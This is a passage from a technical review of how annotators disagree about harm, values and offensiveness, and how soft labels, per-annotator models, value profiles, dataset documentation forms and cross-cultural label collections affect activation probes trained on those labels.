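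Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had five annotators look for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. For example, someone who refuses a vaccine because she wants children one day leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches of about 185 tweets. It was 0.69 and 0.75 for the two batches that annotators 1, 2 and 3 labelled, and 0.22 and 0.28 for the two that annotators 3, 4 and 5 labelled.

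Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the variation in alpha to the make-up of the teams, but alpha also ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 across three batches labelled by the same team, annotators 2, 3 and 4. Differences between the tweets may have contributed, and so may fatigue, since annotators reported that their work got much worse after two hours in a day.

Annotators can also give a text the same label but interpret it differently. Two annotators marked the same tweet about vaccine data as an enthymeme, which counts as agreement in alpha, but one reconstructed an argument about false data and the other an argument about political control.

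### Separating mistakes from different judgements

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. In their model, the label that annotator i gives to text j on occasion t depends on five things:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

The function f turns these into one of the available labels. The table applies each term to the groups from the four-text example, where X counts only injury as a violation and Y also counts disrespect.

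| Term | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The shared reading of a text | Everyone considers a beating a violation |
| δᵢⱼ | An annotator's own reading of that text | A member of Y objects to a public humiliation and a member of X does not |
| βⱼ | The difficulty of the text | Nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sarcastic |
| ρᵢ | An annotator's stable tendency | One annotator regularly misses sarcasm |
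| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | A tired annotator picks the wrong label |

If item j has a single correct label, μⱼ, then δᵢⱼ is zero for every annotator and any other label is an error. When annotators have different values, annotator i's label is an error only if it differs from μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, the label that annotator would stand by on reflection.

With only one label per annotator per text, δ and σ can't be separated, because each appears just once for every pair of annotator and text. Repeat labels help. Suppose that an annotator slips with probability e each time, independently. Two passes by the same person then differ on a share s = 2e(1 − e) of the texts. If two equally careful annotators intend different labels on a share d of the texts, they will be seen to differ on

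D = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s, which gives d = (D − s)/(1 − 2s)

The two annotators above differed on 10% of texts, so D = 0.10. If each contradicted their own earlier labels on 10% of texts, d would be 0 and slips would explain all of the disagreement. If each contradicted themselves on only 2%, d would be 0.083 and most of the disagreement would be stable. Stable disagreement can still come from a mistake that an annotator makes consistently, so researchers also need to ask annotators whether they stand by their labels.

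Chew and colleagues found a dataset, VariErr, with most of what this requires. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and explained each label. Two months later, the same four annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Errors, meaning labels that differed from the consensus, varied more between texts than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses. Ambiguous texts had about nine times the odds of an error, but this result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

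Counting a label as an error only if its own author later rejected it reversed the pattern. Errors then varied much more between annotators (standard deviation 1.19) than between texts (0.05). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous texts. They apparently found their readings of those texts coherent even where others disagreed.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. But an annotator who rejects many of their own labels may just be a strict reviewer or a careless labeller. The reviews of all the labels are better evidence for δ, because some pairs of labeller and reviewer agreed more than their individual habits would predict. This effect had a standard deviation of 0.48, compared with 1.08 for differences in reviewers' strictness. The 16 pairs include each person reviewing their own work, so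 part of the effect may come from people recognising and approving of their own reasoning.

Chew and colleagues caution that such patterns don't prove a difference in values, since two people may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. The study used four annotators and a task about inference, so it mainly demonstrates the method. Applying it to harm or loyalty would take more annotators, all labelling the same texts, with repeat labels and a later review. DICES-350 does have every annotator rate the same conversations.

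### Soft labels

With soft labels, logistic regression keeps the same loss but uses the share of annotators who said yes as the label y. The loss for each text is smallest when the probe's predicted probability equals that share, so a text that three of five annotators labelled yes pulls the prediction towards 0.6 instead of 1. Researchers can get the same result by including each text once per annotator with that annotator's label, because the losses for the copies add up to the soft-label loss times the number of annotators.

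*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people really disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target and a single label distorts it. That would explain why training on these distributions, called soft labels, tends to improve calibration, which is how well a classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifiers for personal attacks had already improved when trained on the share of annotators who labelled a comment as an attack.

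The results of the enthymeme study are less clear. Pastor and Oostdijk trained the same small language model, DeBERTa, as a text classifier on majority labels and on soft labels. On 149 held-out tweets, soft labels raised recall, the share of enthymemes the classifier found, from 0.608 to 0.706. These figures are consistent with 51 enthymemes in the test set, so the gain would be five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, soft labels lowered recall from 0.671 to 0.648. The F1 score for enthymemes rose in both tests, but only from 0.600 to 0.608 in cross-validation.

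The two models also had different training objectives. The majority-label model used a class-weighted loss, while the soft-label model used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that their results do not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement.

Their soft labels were not shares of votes either. They came from the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes that each text has one true label, estimates how reliable each annotator is, and calculates the probability that the true label is yes. Suppose that three annotators say no and two say yes, that each is right 80% of the time, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The probability of yes is then

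0.8² × 0.2³/(0.8² × 0.2³ + 0.8³ × 0.2²) = 0.2

When ten annotators split six to four, the minority label's share of votes stays at 0.4, but its Dawid–Skene probability drops to 0.06. Adding annotators in the same proportion lowers the probability that the method assigns to the minority label. This is sensible if the minority made mistakes. If its members have different values, however, the method removes their judgement almost as thoroughly as a majority vote does.

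### Five annotators and the four texts

Suppose three annotators from group X and two from group Y label the four texts from the earlier example. All five agree on three of the texts. On the fourth, which contains only disrespect, both annotators from Y say yes and all three from X say no.

| Text | Activation | Majority label | Soft label | Soft-label probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
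| Disrespect only | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The majority labels are identical to X's, so a probe trained on them is identical to X's probe. Fitting the soft labels by least squares gives the weights (0.8, 0.2) and a constant of 0.1. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with X's and 0.86 with Y's. The soft labels give Y's view some influence, but the probe is still closer to X's.

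The disrespect-only text scores 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 labels it harmless and still discards Y's judgement. If a share q of the annotators objects to this text and the other labels stay the same, it scores 3q/4, which passes 0.5 only when more than two-thirds object. With three members of Y and two of X, the majority label would be yes, but the soft-label probe would score the text 0.45, below the threshold. This happens because a weighted sum can't exactly reproduce Y's rule, under which a text with both wrongs is no worse than a text with one.

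Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the probe match Y on all four texts, so the soft labels preserved information that the majority labels lost. This works only because Y flags everything X flags and more. If the two minority annotators instead counted disrespect but not injury, the weights would be (0.6, 0.4) with a constant of zero. The injury-only text would then score 0.6 and the disrespect-only text 0.4, so any threshold low enough to flag the disrespect-only text would also flag the injury-only text.

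### One output per annotator

A soft label records how many annotators objected, but not which ones. To keep that information, researchers can give a classifier one output per annotator. In a model from 2022 by Davani and colleagues, which Parappan and Henao (2025), in *Learning Subjective Label Distributions via Sociocultural Descriptors*, describe, the classifier predicts each annotator's label and then combines the predictions into a final decision. For a probe on fixed activations, the equivalent is a separate set of weights for each annotator a:

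pₐ = σ(wₐ·h + bₐ)

Each annotator's weights are trained only on the texts that annotator labelled. *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 model, which was a text classifier and not a probe, classified hate speech better than a model that did not treat annotators separately.

Least squares gives each of the three X annotators in the example the weights (1, 0), and each of the two Y annotators the weights (½, ½) with a constant of ¼. The Y outputs score the disrespect-only text 0.75, and the X outputs score it 0. Averaging the weights and constants across all five annotators gives (0.8, 0.2) and 0.1, the same as the soft-label probe. With least squares, the average always equals the soft-label probe if all annotators label the same texts. Separate outputs therefore contain everything in the soft-label probe, and they also let readers see which annotators' labels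 produced each score.

Their main weakness is that they have no output for a person who labelled nothing. Lo and colleagues consider this the normal situation, because the people who use a system rarely labelled its training data. Their framework tests models on people absent from the main training data, and some versions give the model a few labels from each new person to adapt to.

Parappan and Henao instead predict labels from an annotator's background. A language model suggests values that might lead someone to call a text safe or unsafe, and a neural network combines these with the annotator's age, gender, education and similar characteristics. They report that the method predicts the distribution of annotators' toxicity labels with good calibration. But two annotators with the same recorded background always get the same prediction, so the method can't represent a disagreement between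 them.

### Values that people see in social media posts

A person's answers to a few test questions can provide more specific information than their background. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,079 Americans which values they saw in posts from X. Each person rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and achievement. All the annotators of one post, "Not all disabilities are visible!", agreed that it expressed concern for equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

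Participants had to complete training and pass a short test before starting, but they still agreed very little. For each post, Epstein and colleagues correlated one person's ranking of the 19 values with another's.

| Compared with an individual's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
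| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

These correlations exaggerate the disagreement. Most ratings are zero, so if two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues also had to leave out cases where neither person saw any values. The two people agreed perfectly in those cases, but the correlation is undefined.

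Some of the disagreement was systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. If this applies to other datasets, a probe for achievement trained on ambitious annotators' labels would tend to classify more texts as expressing achievement.

The personalised model combined the fine-tuned GPT-4o's ratings with each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. To choose the questions, Epstein and colleagues had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and looked for the combinations of post and value that best captured their disagreements. They emphasise that the model agrees with people 66% better than people agree with each other. Much of that gain doesn't depend on personalisation, because a model of the consensus is less noisy than any one rater and can match individuals better without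 any information about them. A fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned model, which shows an improvement of about 14%, from 0.294 to 0.334. The test used new posts but the same people, so it was easier than the one Lo and colleagues recommend.

Here the unmodified GPT-4o matched individuals less well than they matched each other. That is a reason to check the labels behind probes like those in *BACH-V*, which learned values from GPT-4o's scores without any comparison with human ratings. The texts, values and prompts were different, so 0.165 is not an estimate for those probes.

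### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each annotator in words. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain those ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, the decoder, reads this profile and a new text and predicts the person's rating. Annotator policy models also infer a person's standards from their labels, but express those standards as weights or rules over a fixed list of concepts.

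To measure how useful a profile is, Sorensen and colleagues compared prediction errors with and without it:

I(profile) = H(rating | text) − H(rating | text, profile)

H is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave the person's actual rating. They trained a separate decoder for each case and tested it on people it had not seen. They divided I(profile) by I(examples), the improvement from giving the decoder the person's past ratings directly. If H were 0.60 without information about the person, 0.50 with past ratings and 0.53 with a profile, the profile would keep 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of the usable information.

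On each of the four large datasets, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of what the decoder could learn from past ratings. This percentage doesn't measure how much the profiles captured of all the differences between people. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" were individual values, rights and duties rather than people. Smaller encoders wrote less useful profiles, which brought no significant improvement on DICES.

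Demographic information generally helped much less, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predicted many answers. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES annotators into two groups by profile, group membership alone kept 60% of the usable information. The groups differed mainly in their general sensitivity to toxicity. When the researchers used four groups, demographics were spread almost evenly across them. Separate probes for men and women, or for different age groups, might therefore miss the largest division among the annotators.

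General sensitivity could as easily be a stable tendency (ρ in Chew and colleagues' terms) as a difference in values (δ). The profile also contains only the encoder's guess about a person's reasons, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that several sets of values may fit the same ratings. They suggest letting people correct their own profiles, which would provide some of the self-review the measurement framework requires.

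### Activation probes for demographic groups

These models predict labels from text. Probes that learn separate annotator groups' labels from the same activations are harder to find. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) does something close to this with opinion surveys. For each demographic group and survey question, it takes a language model's activation at the point where the model outputs an opinion. A linear probe then predicts a soft label for that group, which is how its real members divided among the answers.

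Before training, the study compresses each activation to at most 128 numbers. It tests every probe on a group left out of training, using 250 questions for each type of group and 33,395 combinations in total. It compares the probe with the model's own answers and with a baseline that predicts the average of the other groups' answers. The baseline is needed because most groups answer many questions alike, so a probe could look accurate after learning only the typical answer.

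In a pilot, the study added a penalty that pulled predictions for similar groups together. The probe with this penalty did no better than a plain probe, and both did worse than simple shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates towards a common average. Anyone who trains probes for separate annotator groups should compare them with these two simpler methods, since a more elaborate model of the groups may add nothing.

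The labels in this experiment record what groups think about public questions, not which texts they consider harmful or disloyal, so the experiment does not test labelling conventions. It could show that activations contain information about a group's opinions, but not how a harm probe changes when another group labels its examples.

### When a single label is better

A single label suits prescriptive datasets, where an annotator who departs from a clear written policy, even sincerely, has made a mistake. A soft label would train the probe partly on that mistake. For tasks with one shared standard, Chew and colleagues recommend spending money on clearer instructions and less ambiguous texts rather than on collecting more opinions. The people responsible for a policy may also have a legitimate right to overrule the annotators, for instance because the law requires it.

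Small groups of annotators also give imprecise estimates of disagreement. If 40% of a population would object to a text, the share who object among five randomly chosen annotators has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/5), or 22 percentage points. If two groups of 25 annotators are each about evenly split, the difference between their shares has a standard error of 14 points, so a gap of 20 points on a single text could easily be chance. Sorensen and colleagues' results were also much noisier on their two datasets with fewer than 10,000 ratings.

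Training on many texts averages out some of the noise in the labels, but it doesn't make a few annotators representative. If two members of a community label 10,000 texts, the resulting probe direction can be very stable, but it reflects their judgement. Presenting it as the community's view could misrepresent the other members more than a general label would.

These arguments support a single label when someone has written down and justified the standard behind it, but they offer less support for a majority vote among annotators who had no such standard.

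## Recording who labelled the data, and collecting labels in several communities

To judge whether a single label is justified, readers need to know who assigned it and what standard they followed. Researchers have proposed several forms for recording this. Others have collected labels for the same task from people in many countries, and also shown how the labels vary.

### Data statements, datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets

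A data statement describes a language dataset's texts and the people behind them. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask for the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. They want the same details about the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. This is useful when a language model such as GPT-4o does the labelling, because the data statement can still describe the researchers who wrote its prompt.

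Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021), in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, define "synthetic text" as text produced by an algorithm rather than a person. They tell dataset makers to state when information is missing. If a dataset builds on older ones, its makers should link only to the documentation for its immediate sources, so readers may have to follow several links to find out who first labelled a text.

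*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from electronics, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover who collected the data and for what pay, how the makers cleaned and labelled it, and whether they saved the raw data. Saving the raw data matters for value labels because the texts a filter removed often show where its author set the cutoff. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets to track provenance or to prove that a dataset measures what its name suggests.

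In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) ask the most about annotation. Dataset makers have to give the exact instructions, describe the subjective aspects of the task, and state whether they sought out or excluded certain perspectives. They also have to report what they learned about disagreements, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether the annotators include members of the communities that a model trained on the data may affect.

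Díaz and colleagues illustrate the form by filling it in for an imaginary set of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The set's makers recruit people who have experienced online harassment, expecting them to be more likely to identify tweets as toxic. They also exclude anyone who doesn't label certain tweets as toxic. Other researchers might object to either choice, and can use the information in the form to do so. The instructions define toxicity as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion", so readers can tell that rudeness alone is enough to make a tweet toxic. Users of Perspective, by contrast, saw a definition that differed from the scheme the annotators applied.

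### How often dataset makers complete these records

Good figures on how often dataset makers record who labelled their data are hard to find. In 2018, Bender and Friedman wrote that detailed descriptions of annotators were very rare, and that papers usually called them just experts or crowdworkers. They cited two surveys of conference papers, in which 33% to 81% of papers didn't even name the language they studied. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many dataset makers still do not document annotators' identities.

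*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) calls datasheets and model cards (a similar form for models) popular because each has more than 2,000 citations, and mentions that model cards are used on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But researchers can cite a form without filling it in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that registries refuse training datasets without a datasheet, which suggests that many datasets still lack one.

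One reason labellers go undocumented is the work involved. A datasheet has more than fifty questions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) completed datasheets for three popular datasets but used a shorter form for the rest, on the grounds that full datasheets would not scale with limited resources. Support for documentation within a company may not be enough to get it done. CrowdWorkSheets had two authors who worked at Jigsaw, which never documented the annotators behind Perspective.

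When a model writes or labels the examples, a script can save much of the information automatically, including the model's version, the prompt and the filter settings. Gebru and colleagues oppose automatic datasheets because they want dataset makers to reflect on their choices. That is a good reason for people to answer questions about definitions and intended uses themselves, but not for them to copy out prompts by hand.

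### A record for probe data

These forms mostly concern datasets that people labelled, and they leave out some of the choices that shape a probe, such as which layer it reads. The table shows what a fuller record could contain, with an invented probe for disrespect as the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Treating someone as unworthy of consideration", written by two researchers in Toronto |
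| Intended use | Checking replies from an English-language customer-service chatbot in Canada |
| Source of texts | A language model wrote 1,200 pairs of sentences in March 2026 (exact version and sampling settings attached) |
| Prompt | Attached in full, with ten example pairs by the researchers |
| Negative examples | The same scene, rewritten so that nobody is disrespectful |
| Labels | Set by the prompt. A second model then scored each sentence from 1 to 10 for disrespect, without a definition |
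| Filter | Removed 420 pairs in which the disrespectful sentence scored below 8 or the other one above 3 (all attached) |
| Human check | Five Toronto residents aged 22 to 35 used the definition to label 100 kept pairs and 100 removed pairs (individual labels attached) |
| Combining labels | Majority vote, which matched the prompt's labels for 94 of the kept pairs and 70 of the removed ones |
| Probe | Difference in means at the last token of layer 18, the layer with the highest AUROC on 80 kept pairs (model version attached) |
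| Stability | Cosine of 0.97 between directions from random halves of the pairs, and 0.78 with a direction from another model's texts |
| Unknown | The annotators' ethnicity and native languages, and how people elsewhere would label the texts |

The researchers chose the layer using only texts that had passed the filter, so the AUROC covers only cases that the second model found clear. The filter removed 35% of the pairs. People agreed with the prompt's labels on 70% of those, compared with 94% of the pairs that passed. Across all 1,200 pairs, the estimated agreement is about 86% (0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.70).

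The removed pairs may be even more informative. Suppose that in 150 of them, a young person contradicts an older relative in public. The first model wrote these scenes as examples of disrespect, but the second gave them middling scores, so the filter removed them. A company that wants to use the probe where people take deference to elders seriously would then know which examples to add.

If a provider withdraws the generating model, nobody can use the recorded prompt to produce the texts again, so the researchers need to publish the texts too. Detailed descriptions of five annotators could identify them, and Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges in such cases. The record also cannot show how people outside Toronto would label the texts, so someone has to collect labels from them.

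### Offensiveness, preferences and moral dilemmas

For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions, including Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa. Each person rated 40 English comments from Jigsaw's public datasets on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The 4,554 comments got about 38 ratings each, or nearly five per region. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own definitions.

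Ratings from China, Brazil and Egypt differed significantly from those elsewhere. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. A majority of raters found a comment about transgender athletes offensive in four regions, including North America and Latin America, but not in the other four, including Western Europe.

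A single comment like this is weak evidence, because Davani and colleagues picked it as one of those with the most disagreement. If half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majority among five raters in each region would be as random as a coin toss, and the eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time. Patterns across thousands of comments are more reliable.

Participants could also say that they didn't understand a comment, and the main analyses left these answers out. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said this about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). Since the English comments were probably not harder for North Americans, people elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings are guesses.

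For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations in English with 21 language models and rate the replies. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving the reply a participant liked best among those shown.

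PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so few of them rated replies to the same question. This makes it harder than in D3CODE to separate differences in preference from differences in topic. When participants asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed.

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced UniMoral, a collection of moral dilemmas from psychology and social media in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Annotators chose an action for each dilemma and labelled the ethical principles, contributing factors and consequences. The dataset also includes the annotators' moral and cultural profiles. Annotators labelled the dilemmas separately in each language, which avoids translated examples that keep their English labels.

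In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the written judgements of 13 open models with UniMoral's majority label in each language. Weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible answers according to how common each answer is, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. They conclude that English labels and translation cannot fully explain why models do best in English.

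The scores are weaker evidence of a difference in moral views. If a question has two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one gets a weighted F1 of 0.33, almost exactly the Hindi score. A poor understanding of Hindi could therefore explain the models' result. Disagreement among the Hindi annotators, which a majority label conceals, could also explain it. On another dataset, labelled by Chinese annotators, the models scored highest in Russian translation, which is hard to explain by shared culture.

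### Story morals in 14 languages

Open-ended questions show what people value without giving them a list of categories to choose from. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people what lesson they drew from a story. From Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, one reader might learn that hard work pays off and another that those with resources should share. The study covers 14 pairs of language and country, such as Portuguese and Brazil. Wu and Piper took one novel from each country, machine-translated its Wikipedia summary into all 14 languages, and collected three morals for each story in each language, for a total of 588 morals, each from a different person.

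Wu and Piper measured the similarity of two morals as the cosine of their text embeddings. Morals written for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher when both writers used the same language (p = 0.054). They see this difference as small but potentially meaningful cultural variation. It also means that knowing a person's language barely helps predict which moral they will write. However, embeddings mainly capture what a sentence is about, so a moral that praises obedience and one that warns against it could score as similar.

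The language models they tested wrote morals that varied less across languages than people's did and relied on a narrower set of widely shared values. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found something similar when people and GPT-4o derived social norms from film plots. Other annotators rated the model's norms about as accurate as people's but less specific to the culture. Researchers who have a model write culturally varied examples for a probe may therefore get less variety than they asked for.

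### UniVaR's map of models' values

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more languages but uses only answers from models. Its system, UniVaR, starts with 87 values from international surveys and psychological theories. Language models wrote questions about these values, and the researchers kept 4,296 of them. They paraphrased and translated the questions, collected answers from 15 language models across 25 languages, and translated the answers back into English. This produced about one million question–answer pairs.

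They trained a text-embedding model on answers from eight of the models to give similar vectors to answers from the same model in the same language, and different vectors to the rest. Each label is therefore one of 127 combinations of model and language, such as ChatGLM in Chinese.

A linear probe on these vectors identified the right combination for 18.67% of answers, compared with 11.76% with the best ordinary text embedding and 0.78% for guessing. To check whether the vectors only captured writing style, the researchers also used questions unrelated to values. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 2.55% accurate on those questions, compared with 20.37% on questions about values. However, UniVaR was trained only on value questions, which may explain part of the difference.

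The UniVaR probe reads vectors computed from the text of an answer, not the activations of the model that wrote it. Its labels also come from models, so it can show that a model answers moral questions differently in Arabic and English, but not that the Arabic answers resemble the views of Arabic speakers. The training objective also treats two models with identical values as different, so the probe can use anything that helps distinguish their answers, including a habit of refusing certain questions.

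### Country and language as stand-ins for community

Researchers use country and language to represent communities because both are easy to record, but they match communities only roughly. Wu and Piper call their language-country pairs a proxy. Liu and colleagues wanted norms from people in China, India, Iran and the United States, but the workers on their recruitment platform all lived in English-speaking countries. So they accepted people who had spent at least five of the past 15 years in the relevant country, and showed them pictures of subjects such as flags and festivals to remind them of its culture. The norms may therefore reflect what emigrants associate with home.

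Variation within a region can also be much larger than variation between regions. Davani and colleagues measured agreement between people labelling comments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14 for people from the same region, and between 0.09 and 0.11 for people from different regions. People in the Sinosphere agreed with each other no more than with people from elsewhere. Agreement would be higher on ordinary comments, because half of the comments in the study came from a selection that favoured divisive ones. Grouping people by their answers to a moral questionnaire instead of by region did not clearly improve agreement. It reached 0.18 in one of the six groups, but members of another agreed less with each other (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10).

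These low figures don't mean that regions are alike, because individual differences cancel out in an average. If the agreement figures are treated as correlations, the correlation between the true averages of groups A and B is about

r_AB/√(r_A × r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the agreement within each group, and r_AB is the agreement between them. Agreement was 0.14 within Sub-Saharan Africa, about 0.12 on average within the other regions, and 0.10 between Sub-Saharan Africa and the others. That gives 0.10/√(0.14 × 0.12), or 0.77. The regions' average ratings could differ noticeably even though individuals in the same region hardly agree.

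A reliable average rating requires many raters. The average of n ratings has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the agreement between raters. If r is 0.14, the reliability is 0.45 with five raters and 0.89 with fifty. D3CODE has about five raters per region for each comment, so it can show a region's tendencies over many comments but not its view of a particular comment.

Researchers can also regroup the annotators in D3CODE, PRISM and UniMoral, which all include information about individuals, but only by characteristics that were recorded. Davani and colleagues did not collect sexual orientation, which they considered too sensitive, and did not analyse divisions specific to one region, such as caste.

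Labels collected in several languages can be hard to compare, because a translation of "loyalty" or "respect" may not cover the same acts as the original word. D3CODE avoids this problem by using English throughout, but this excludes anyone who doesn't read English well. Farid and colleagues translated an English dictionary of moral words into other languages and checked it by translating it back. A word can pass this check and still apply to different behaviour. Concrete questions reduce the problem, so UniMoral's labels for what a person would do are probably easier to compare than its labels for ethical principles. Researchers can also test a category by asking people in each community which acts from the same list belong in it.

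### Choosing how to combine the labels

Even if every community's labels are perfect, the final label can depend on how they are combined. Suppose that 60 annotators come from community A, 30 from B and 10 from C, and that 30% of those in A, 60% in B and 90% in C consider a text harmful. Across all 100 annotators, 45% consider it harmful, so the majority label is "harmless". Giving each community equal weight raises the figure to 60%, so the same answers produce the label "harmful".

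Recruitment can determine how much each region counts without anyone noticing. D3CODE has between 516 and 554 people from each region, so a simple average gives Oceania about as much weight as the Indian cultural sphere, which has a far larger population. Weighting by population would let the largest regions dominate the average. Kirk and colleagues found that an average can also hide worse results for a minority. When they simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a language model for everyone, the average rating across the US population was at least as good as with 100 representative Americans, but non-white participants were worse off.

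One option is to release individual labels so that other researchers can combine them differently. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining them. Another option is to train a separate probe for each community and choose among them based on where people will use the system. Díaz and colleagues ask which communities a model will affect, which is a starting point for that choice. But Davani and colleagues warn against treating any group's labels as more correct, or assuming that a group that finds more content offensive should have different moderation rules. Someone must still decide whose labels count, and a record for the probe should name that person and give their reasons.

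### Use in activation probes

Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM participants' choices to find the direction for shared preferences, mentioned earlier, in a reward model's activations. That direction represents what users have in common, so it doesn't distinguish communities. The studies that introduced D3CODE, UniMoral and the story morals examine people's labels and models' written answers, and it is unclear whether anyone has trained activation probes on these datasets.

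D3CODE is best suited to comparing communities because people from every region rated the same comments. A researcher could record a model's activations for the 4,554 comments once and train eight probes on them, each with labels from a different region. As with DICES-350, training probes on labels from random groups of annotators would show how much probes differ by chance. If the regional probes differed no more than the random ones, region would be the wrong way to group people for this task.
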